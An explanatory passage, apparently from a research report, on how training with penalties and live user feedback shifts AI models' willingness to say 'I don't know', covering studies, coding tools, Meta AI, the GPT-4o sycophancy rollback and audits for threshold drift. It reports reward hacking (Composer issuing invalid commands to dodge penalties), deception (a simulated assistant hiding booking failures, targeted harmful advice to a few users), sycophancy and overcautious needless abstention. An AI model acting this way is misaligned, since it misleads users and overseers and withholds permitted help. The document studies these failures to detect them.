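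### Penalties that set a level of risk

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a penalty of L set the confidence threshold for answering at L/(1 + L). They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B at each of six penalties, using 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

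The model with a penalty of 10 almost did the same. At about step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the harder ones. A developer who stopped training at step 80 would have released a model that was far too cautious, and one who compared steps 80 and 300 could have mistaken the recovery from overcaution for erosion.

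On harder problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions, a larger model showed a more gradual trade-off. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and got only about 63% right, down from about 89%. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25% and the model still got 87.6% right.

The researchers also tried to train a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A product that serves both trivia players and doctors may therefore need two models, or an abstention cut-off applied outside the model.

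Asking a model again when it abstains may lower its threshold for answering without any training. In one method for recovering coverage, the researchers took the model trained on puzzles with a penalty of 1, asked it again up to 64 times whenever it abstained, and kept the first answer it gave. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while wrong or unusable replies rose from 3% to 7%. A "try again" button could have the same effect, since users who dislike "I don't know" can keep pressing it until the model guesses.

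### Abstaining too much

A model rewarded for abstaining may abstain on questions it could have answered. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a two-part reward and penalizes these unnecessary abstentions.

- **Answerable questions:** 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".
- **Unanswerable questions:** 0.3 for "I don't know", a further 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing, and 0 for anything else.

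They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the format with 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with the reward on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable maths questions. The table shows results on their own test for this model and for versions trained with a smaller penalty or without unanswerable questions.

| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Correct abstention |
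|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Without the penalty, the model said "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions it should have answered. The full version kept needless abstention close to its original level. It also correctly explained what was missing from 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. But accuracy was ten points higher when training didn't teach abstention at all (last row).

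This reward discourages admissions of ignorance even more than the usual 1-or-0 rule. When a question has an answer, "I don't know" scores lower than a wrong answer, so the implied threshold is −1 and the model should guess however unsure it is. A developer could see abstention on unanswerable questions rise from 9% to 68% while the reward discouraged the model from admitting ignorance on answerable ones, such as someone's birthday.

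### When a model never tries abstaining

Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces. Terven and colleagues point out that if every sampled reply is an answer, changing the penalty for answering shifts all the rewards equally and so does not train the model to abstain.

Jha and colleagues encountered this problem on MATH. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the questions, so only about one in 400 groups of eight sampled replies would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite answered 66% of the questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and never abstained.

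To give reinforcement learning some abstentions to reinforce, the researchers first trained a copy of Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this copy got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. The researchers describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. But compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 31 points lower and its error rate only 8 points lower, which is an improvement only if the confidence threshold for answering should be about 80% or higher. Training Granite to abstain on the questions it had got wrong worked even worse. After that first stage, about 60% of its replies were "I don't know", and it never recovered.

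Training can also make a model abstain too often. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them, which is the apple taster's problem again. The paper instead has the model always answer and state its confidence, and rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. In its experiments, this gave better accuracy and calibration than rewarding abstention. Without the reward for right answers, a model could achieve perfect calibration by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence in them.

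Mohamadi and colleagues got a different result when they compared the two approaches on MATH. Stated confidence and direct training on the penalty scored about the same when errors were not penalized, but direct training did better when they were. Stated confidence still has one practical advantage, since the developer can change the cut-off later without retraining the model.

### From answer keys to user reactions

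These experiments show that training can make a model abstain much more or much less often within tens or hundreds of steps. The rewards all came from answer keys or automated graders and no users took part, so the experiments don't establish that users' reactions would have the same effect.

By the earlier formula for user reactions, user feedback would give the same average rewards as the answer key in the hallucination tax experiments if a thumbs-down counted as much as a thumbs-up, users noticed half of all errors and nobody minded "I don't know". Right answers would then earn 1 on average, and wrong answers and abstentions would earn 0. If users notice fewer errors, their feedback encourages guessing more strongly than an answer key does.

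The averages may match, but training on these users' ratings would need more data to make the same change, because they would reward half of the wrong answers and punish the other half, while an answer key grades consistently. Shi and colleagues also used no other reward in their standard training. A company that adds thumbs-up data to several other rewards, as OpenAI did in April 2025, might see a much smaller effect, or none if another reward penalizes errors.

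### Training on preferences

Training on preference data from people or AI judges more closely resembles training on user feedback. Measurements do not consistently support the usual view, given in the position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), that RLHF hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models gave mostly high ratings after preference training and a wider range of ratings before it. The researchers also attached random confidence ratings to identical answers and found that reward models scored an answer higher when its confidence rating was high, even if the answer was bad.

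They conclude that PPO with an ordinary reward model worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in nine of 12 tests, often because accuracy rose closer to the high confidence. For Mistral 7B, the gap grew in five of six tests on maths, science and common-sense questions, by at most 1.4 points.

Their main fix retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence in the reply people chose and low confidence in the one they rejected. On common-sense questions, this reduced Llama's calibration gap from 17% to 12%. The method needs no answer key because it treats the chosen reply as the better one. But if real users choose replies without noticing the errors in them, it could also teach the reward model to favour high confidence in those errors.

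Other results conflict too. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), average calibration error fell slightly, from 0.112 to 0.101, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse than ordinary training on examples did. In its preference pairs for trivia and maths, the preferred reply was the correct answer and the rejected one was blank. This resembles feedback from users who dislike getting no answer, except that the pairs never favoured a wrong answer. The experiment measured the model's confidence but not how often it abstained after training.

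Calibration and abstention can also move in opposite directions. Moon found that overconfidence rose during preference training, but all four model families scored better afterwards on short questions with a stated 75% threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues found that preference training mostly increased correct abstention, and their results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with this. The model's developers had repeated rounds of example and preference training. The Llama result is some evidence against steady erosion, but the rounds mixed two kinds of training and the comparison covers only the start and the end.

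Whether training on feedback makes a model hedge more or less may depend mostly on what the judges prefer. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model that answers questions about images hedged more after DPO on an AI judge's ratings. The share of its replies with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one test, from 77% to 100% on another and from 11% to 55% on a third. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for hedged language. Real users may have the opposite preference. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a model trained to predict users' thumbs-ups favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

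## Products that train on live user feedback

Several companies train their products on real users' reactions, and some have published the results. The most detailed reports are about coding tools, where abstaining usually means showing nothing. A programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing, so this probably annoys people less than a chatbot's "I don't know" does.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts the next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract people, so Jackson and colleagues wanted the model to learn when to show nothing.

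They illustrate the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

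The code contains no cut-off. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes the choices that earned more points more likely. This works only with user reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version every couple of hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 and they would accept 32% of those, or about 25 again. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54.

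A higher threshold alone can't explain this result, because it would also have blocked some suggestions that programmers wanted. The model must also have become better at predicting edits or at recognising when it couldn't. The threshold probably rose too, since the model lost points for unwanted suggestions but not for staying silent, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the old model's threshold.

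Feedback made this product more willing to withhold suggestions because of how Cursor scored the choice to show nothing. Programmers have no button for reporting that they wanted a suggestion when none appeared. Cursor also set the target acceptance rate itself, and users' reactions only taught the model which suggestions met it.

The target, however, applies to acceptance rather than correctness. If programmers accept 80% of correct suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, a suggestion reaches a 25% chance of acceptance when it is about 21% likely to be correct. If they accept 30% of wrong suggestions, every suggestion exceeds 25%, even those to which the model assigns no chance of being correct.

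### What the accept rate leaves out

GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, applied its cut-off outside the model. According to Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the programmer would accept the suggestion.

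Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where such a cut-off should be if the aim is to save time. Every suggestion costs the time spent waiting for it and reading it. An accepted one saves the difference between writing the code and correcting the suggestion. Showing it is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above

(waiting time + reading time)/(writing time − correcting time).

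If suggested code appears instantly, takes 4 seconds to read and 4 to correct, and would take 20 to write by hand, the threshold is 4/16, or 25%. If it would take only 8 seconds to write, the threshold is 100%. The best threshold therefore varies by suggestion, but the researchers couldn't predict these times well and filtered suggestions only by their chance of acceptance.

They tested their filter on two weeks of Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. At one setting, it would have hidden 53 of every 100 suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91% of those. The accept rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%, but programmers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. The paper puts the new accept rate at 45.6% but calls that a likely overestimate. Cursor's result looks better because the number of accepted suggestions didn't fall.

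Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing, so a rejection may mean only that the suggestion came at a bad moment. For 1,096 suggestions shown to 21 programmers, a model that used only Copilot's records predicted the programmer's decision correctly 62% of the time. Adding what the programmers said they had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised its accuracy to 84%.

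Choosing code suggestions by how likely programmers are to accept them can lower their quality. The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, so a model that maximizes acceptance may offer only the first line. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 Python problems. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and scored the pieces with a model that predicts whether programmers will accept a suggestion. When the prompt already included some of the solution's code, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of one). Some of this bias toward short pieces may have come from Copilot, since the scoring model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short.

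GitHub ran into a similar problem with Copilot. *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible accept rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead padded its suggestions with comments, until the engineers penalized unnecessary ones.

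A developer can also raise the accept rate just by making fewer suggestions and showing only those the model is more confident about. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* describes how the company avoided this by keeping the frequency of suggestions constant when it rebuilt the autocomplete in its Windsurf editor. It reports that the new model wrote 54% more characters per prediction on average at the same accept rate. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to compare two versions that answer the same share of questions.

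Cognition's users disagreed about how often they wanted suggestions. Some called a model too aggressive, while others said the same model wasn't bold enough. Windsurf now has a setting for how often suggestions appear, so a single threshold doesn't have to suit everyone.

### An autocomplete that moved both ways

GitHub has also published results for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next change. An AI grader supplies the reward in the model's reinforcement learning, so users influence the model only through product decisions. GitHub compared each new release in 2025 with the version then in use. The table's last column is calculated from the first two.

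| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Rate at which users hid suggestions | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The abstention rate fell in April, probably because the model had improved rather than because feedback had eroded its threshold. Programmers saw more suggestions, yet they accepted a larger share of them and hid a smaller share.

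Some developers then complained that the tool made too many suggestions, while others wanted it to be more assertive. GitHub sided mostly with the first group. It added training examples in which the right choice was to make no edit and adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion. Together, the three releases reduced suggestions by about 28%.

Excessive caution can also arise without user feedback. GitHub trained its first attempt at this feature on code changes that programmers had submitted for review, before any users had reacted to the feature. That model tended to leave unfinished code alone and often did nothing.

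### Composer's clarifying questions

Cursor also trains Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, on users' reactions. Composer can edit files and run commands. In 2026, Cursor was releasing new versions of it as often as every five hours.

The method improved the product by Cursor's own measures. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a Tab press, because the programmer has had more time to find mistakes.

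Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question instead avoided the penalty for a bad edit. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but its editing rate fell steeply.

A score of 0 for asking doesn't fully explain the fall in Composer's editing. Tab also got 0 for showing nothing, yet it kept making suggestions because accepted ones earned points. If a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, Composer should make any edit with more than a 50% chance of success, and the fall in editing would stop at that threshold.

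Jackson and colleagues attribute the problem to a quirk in the reward that kept the incentive from reversing, but they don't describe the quirk. A reward that penalized bad edits and gave almost nothing for good ones would have this effect, since asking would nearly always score higher than editing. The engineers were monitoring the editing rate, so they noticed it falling and changed the reward until the rate stabilized.

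Composer also learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It needs correctly formatted commands to read files and run programs, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid ones, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures. A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake by discarding every "I don't know" because it contains no answer to grade. Training would then penalize wrong answers but never abstentions.

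Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users object when the work isn't done. The argument is most convincing for code, where Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and it doesn't apply to errors that users don't notice.

### Learning from missed bugs

Unlike the autocomplete tools, Cursor's automatic code reviewer, Bugbot, gets some feedback on the times it says nothing. In April 2026, Cursor began letting Bugbot learn from three kinds of feedback, which Zhao describes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*: downvotes on its comments, replies explaining what was wrong with a comment, and human reviewers' comments about bugs it had missed.

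The missed bugs matter most here because they give the system an incentive to report problems. With downvotes alone, the safest choice would be to report nothing. A support chatbot that passes questions to human staff, as in the earlier example, could get similar feedback from the staff's answers.

Bugbot turns the feedback into written rules and tries them on new code changes. It activates rules that get enough support and can disable those that keep getting complaints. Users can read, edit or delete the rules, which they couldn't do with a change to the model's weights.

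The share of Bugbot's reported bugs that developers resolved by the time they merged the code rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78% by April 2026. Zhao credits this improvement to offline experiments, so it doesn't measure the effect of the learned rules. A reviewer could also raise this rate by reporting only obvious bugs, although Zhao reports that Bugbot was finding more bugs as the rate rose.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

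A chatbot has to reply with something, so users see every abstention. Meta has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot on live reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Han, Chen and colleagues used as feedback the heart emoji that users can attach to Meta AI's replies. They chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users still being active a week or more later.

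Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards: helpfulness as judged by paid annotators, weighted at 0.7; safety, weighted at 0.3; and predicted hearts, with a weight that varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

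| Weight for hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Harmless requests refused | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The training increased hearts by 9.7% and 28%. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the helpfulness score fell, and the model trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a conversation.

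Both versions of Meta's chatbot trained on hearts asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies as the original did. A question prolonged a conversation that might otherwise have ended with a heart. Composer learned to ask more questions, because asking one protected it from a bad score.

Training a system only to maximize the hearts users give its replies would do little to reward abstention, unless users liked the way it declined. A reply gets either a heart or nothing, so an error that the user notices scores no worse than an "I don't know" that gets no heart, and an unnoticed error can earn a heart.

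Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped. The model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though users did give hearts to answers they believed were correct. The researchers relied on the safety reward to protect refusals of dangerous requests, but that reward wouldn't protect an "I don't know" about a harmless subject such as a birthday.

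They didn't measure how often the model declined to answer because it was uncertain. The closest figure in the table is the share of harmless requests refused, which changed by about one percentage point or less. That doesn't suggest a large change in willingness to answer, but how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it guesses can change independently.

Han and colleagues' method can predict what users will like before a release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from users in live tests. The researchers recommend using the method alongside separate checks, including one for factuality, because a version can be more popular but less accurate.

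### Simulated users who punish bad news

An earlier experiment shows how training can affect a model when users dislike hearing about a failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In each round, they collected positive and negative reactions to the latest version and trained the next version on them.

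In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a trip and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to react badly if the assistant mentions it. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to hide the failure by claiming that the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of the trip, or carrying on as if it had never tried to book.

This is close to threshold erosion because the model stopped admitting that it couldn't do something. It differs in that an assistant that has seen an error message isn't uncertain about whether the booking worked.

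Removing training conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful helped only partly. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making them. A developer who tested only for false claims of success would have missed this change.

The model could also learn to treat users differently. In a therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users approve of harmful advice. The model learned to give such advice to those users and behaved normally with the rest. With so few users affected, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

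An abstention threshold could drop for a small group of users in the same way. Suppose a system abstains on 60% of a set of hard questions, and training then makes it answer everything for 2% of users. The average abstention rate falls only to 58.8%. A test without the cues that identify those users would show no change.

The simulated users' reactions came from language models that followed the researchers' instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence that training moves a model towards the behaviour such feedback rewards, but not that real users give such feedback. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

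### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of live feedback going wrong is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using the product each week. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly afterwards, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the update included fresher training data and changes to memory, as well as the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

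The same dilution could lower an abstention threshold. Suppose the main reward penalizes a wrong answer by 3 points, which gives a threshold of 75%, while users' reactions alone imply a threshold of 0, as in the earlier example where users missed 40% of errors and mildly disliked "I don't know". If user reactions make up 10% of the combined reward, the threshold is 73%. At 30% it is 66%, and at 50% it is 58%. Most tests would miss the effect of a small extra reward, and a developer, seeing no problem, might then increase its weight.

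The update did well in offline tests and an A/B test, although some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but it used those tests mainly to track progress, not to block a release. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Accounts of the warnings differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version (known internally as HH) too sycophantic. Managers approved it because people who tried it came back more often.

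The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Going back one version may not undo a gradual change. If a threshold had slipped a little with each of ten updates, restoring the ninth version would reverse only the last slip. The Decoder reports that the restored March version had problems with sycophancy too. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that company leaders had already begun receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

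Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports anything about abstention, such as how often the model said "I don't know" before and after the update. Sycophancy could have made the model guess more to please users, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination and reliability problems as possible grounds for blocking future releases. This could help it catch a fall in the threshold if its tests include questions the model should decline to answer.

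### Direction of change in each case

| Case | Signal | Reward for not acting | Direction of change | How developers or researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 0 for showing nothing | 21% fewer suggestions | Intended result |
| GitHub next edit suggestions | A/B tests and complaints; an AI grader supplied the training reward | Not published | More suggestions in April, fewer in May and November | A/B tests and complaints |
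| Composer | Edits that users kept and their follow-up messages | No penalty for asking a question | Far fewer edits | Monitoring of the editing rate |
| Bugbot | Downvotes, replies and reports of missed bugs | Negative feedback if a person found a bug it had missed | Effect of live learning not published | Feedback on each rule |
| Meta AI | Hearts, alongside helpfulness and safety rewards | Usually no heart | Fewer closing questions and more goodbyes; abstention not measured | Researchers' reading of replies and word counts |
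| Booking assistant (simulated) | Simulated users' positive and negative reactions | Usually negative for admitting an error | Fewer admissions of failure | An AI judge that reviewed conversations |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, alongside other rewards | Not published | More sycophancy; abstention not reported | Early use and user feedback after release |

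## Checking updates and auditing for drift

Before releasing an update, a developer usually compares it with the version already in use, as GitHub did with its autocomplete. This catches large losses in quality, but a small loss can pass, and the slightly worse version then becomes the standard for the next comparison. Drug researchers call the resulting decline bio-creep.

Many drug trials test whether a new drug is non-inferior to an existing one, meaning at most slightly worse. The largest loss the trial allows is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and each new drug's cure rate is 2 points lower than its predecessor's. Every drug can pass a trial against its predecessor, yet the tenth new drug's cure rate is 20 points lower than the original's.

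### Which version to compare with

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk in medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies agree on an update procedure in advance and then release updates without a new review for each. The researchers simulated several such procedures for diagnostic software, judging the software by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update passed if tests showed that it was better on one measure and at most 5 points worse on the other.

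In a simulation of trade-offs, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The two measures swapped roles each time, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In a simulation of ups and downs, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the final average of the two measures.

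| Approval rule | Trade-offs | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the latest version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 78% | 80% |

In the trade-off simulation, comparing each update with the latest version let both measures fall by about 7 points. Comparing with the first version prevented that, but it worked poorly when performance fluctuated. Once the software had improved well beyond its starting level, a much worse update could still beat the first version, so the rule allowed earlier gains to be lost.

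The rule in the last row did well in both simulations. It requires each update to pass a test against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. It also limits how many bad updates pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, two out of 40 bad updates will pass on average. Feng and colleagues instead limited the expected number of these mistakes to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window.

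Stricter tests delay good updates. According to the paper's text, in a simulation where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, the final versions under one budgeted rule scored about 4 points lower than those under a rule that compared each proposal with the latest version. But the paper's results table gives both rules the same final score, 80.2%, and a gap of only 1.3 points in the average over the whole run (75.7% versus 77.0%).

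The budget also depends on how often the developer releases updates. At one update every two hours, as with Cursor Tab, 0.2 mistakes per 15 rounds could mean approving a bad update about every six days. Feng and colleagues concede that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

The rules also failed when the ranking of versions kept changing. In that simulation, the software ended at 63% under the budgeted rule, compared with 77% if the company had never updated it. A chatbot could have the same problem if one version is better at the questions people ask in tax season and another is better at summer questions.

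### Satisfaction against selective risk

For a chatbot, the two measures could be user satisfaction and accuracy among answered questions, which is one minus selective risk. Training on user feedback may consistently raise satisfaction and lower accuracy. Suppose each update raises satisfaction by 1.25 points and lowers accuracy by 2.5. If each update is compared with the version just before it, satisfaction is higher and accuracy is within 5 points, so every update can pass given enough test questions. After ten updates, accuracy has dropped from 90% to 65%. If updates were instead compared with the first version, the third should fail because it would be 7.5 points less accurate.

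A margin of 5 percentage points may be too wide. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, a system with 95% accuracy averages 0.5 points per answer. At 90% accuracy it averages 0, which is no better than always abstaining. The developer should therefore base the margin, like the threshold, on the penalty for a wrong answer.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator, the NMPA, requires a company that retrains a medical AI on new data to submit it for review if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. The company manages smaller changes itself. Because the reference version stays the same between registrations, small losses in performance add up until a test can detect them.

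However, a test may find no significant difference because it has too few cases. With 200 cases per version and accuracy around 85%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so even a 5-point drop would usually go undetected. A non-inferiority test instead requires the developer to show that the loss is within the allowed margin.

For an abstention threshold, the natural reference is the most recent version whose threshold the developer chose deliberately. The developer can also require each update to match the best accuracy of any approved version at the same coverage, which preserves accuracy gains made since the reference version.

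### An audit procedure

Release checks on satisfaction and accuracy don't directly measure the system's threshold for saying "I don't know." To measure it, the developer needs a probe set of questions that are kept out of training and asked the same way of every version. An audit could work as follows.

1. Ask the new version each question several times, requiring an answer, and estimate its confidence.
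2. Ask each question again under the prompt that real users get, and record whether the system abstains.
3. Estimate the threshold from how abstention changes with confidence.
4. Do the same with the reference version, using the same questions.
5. Add any drop in the threshold, or in the abstention it causes, to a running total.

The probe set should include three kinds of question. Answerable questions show what the system can answer correctly and whether it abstains too much. Unanswerable questions show whether it detects false premises or missing information. Borderline questions, which the reference version answers correctly perhaps 50–90% of the time, are the most informative about the threshold, because a small shift can change whether the system answers or abstains. A probe set with only unanswerable questions could miss erosion. For example, Abstain-R1 learned to abstain on far more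 unanswerable questions under a reward that discouraged it from saying "I don't know" to answerable ones.

When a developer chooses borderline questions, some will look borderline only because the reference version happened to do badly on them, so the next version will seem to have improved even if nothing has changed. The developer can avoid this by using one set of the reference version's answers to choose the questions and a newly sampled set as the baseline.

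Pairs of nearly identical questions can help check whether a system abstains for the right reason. "Who was the British prime minister in 1995?" has an answer, but "Who was the prime minister in 1995?" doesn't identify the country. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 such pairs for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%. Random choices score at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

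### Estimating confidence and the threshold

If a system gives the same answer in 15 of 20 attempts, its agreement rate is 75%. The answer may be less than 75% likely to be correct, because the system can repeat the same mistake. The developer therefore uses the answer key to check how often answers with that agreement rate are right. If they are right 65% of the time, the developer treats 75% agreement as 65% confidence. The developer repeats this check for every version so that inflated confidence isn't mistaken for knowledge.

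Sampling 20 answers to a single question takes a lot of computation and still gives an imprecise estimate, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points at 75% agreement. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) instead uses the average log probability that the model assigns to the words or word fragments in its answer. This measure takes only one answer per question, but the developer needs access to the model's probabilities. With either measure, the sampling settings should stay the same from audit to audit.

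The next step is to fit a curve. Kumaran and colleagues used a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

chance of abstaining = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b × confidence)).

The threshold, a/b, is the confidence at which the system abstains half the time. If a is 3.75 and b is 5, the threshold is 75%, and the system abstains on 62% of questions at 65% confidence and 38% at 85%. If a later version has the same b but an a of 3.5, its threshold is 70%.

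With 1,000 questions near the threshold, the standard error of the abstention rate is about 1.6 points. On this curve, a one-point change in the threshold changes that rate by about 1.25 points, so the threshold's standard error is about 1.3 points. Even with 10,000 questions, which reduce the threshold's standard error to about 0.4 points, a single comparison of two versions can't reliably detect a half-point step.

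The method has other limits. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. When GPT-4o had the option to abstain, its earlier answer was still its most confident one on only 82% of questions, so a forced answer isn't always the one the system would otherwise have withheld. The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after accounting for the probabilities of their answers, so a curve based on one confidence measure is only an approximation.

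### Why one accuracy score isn't enough

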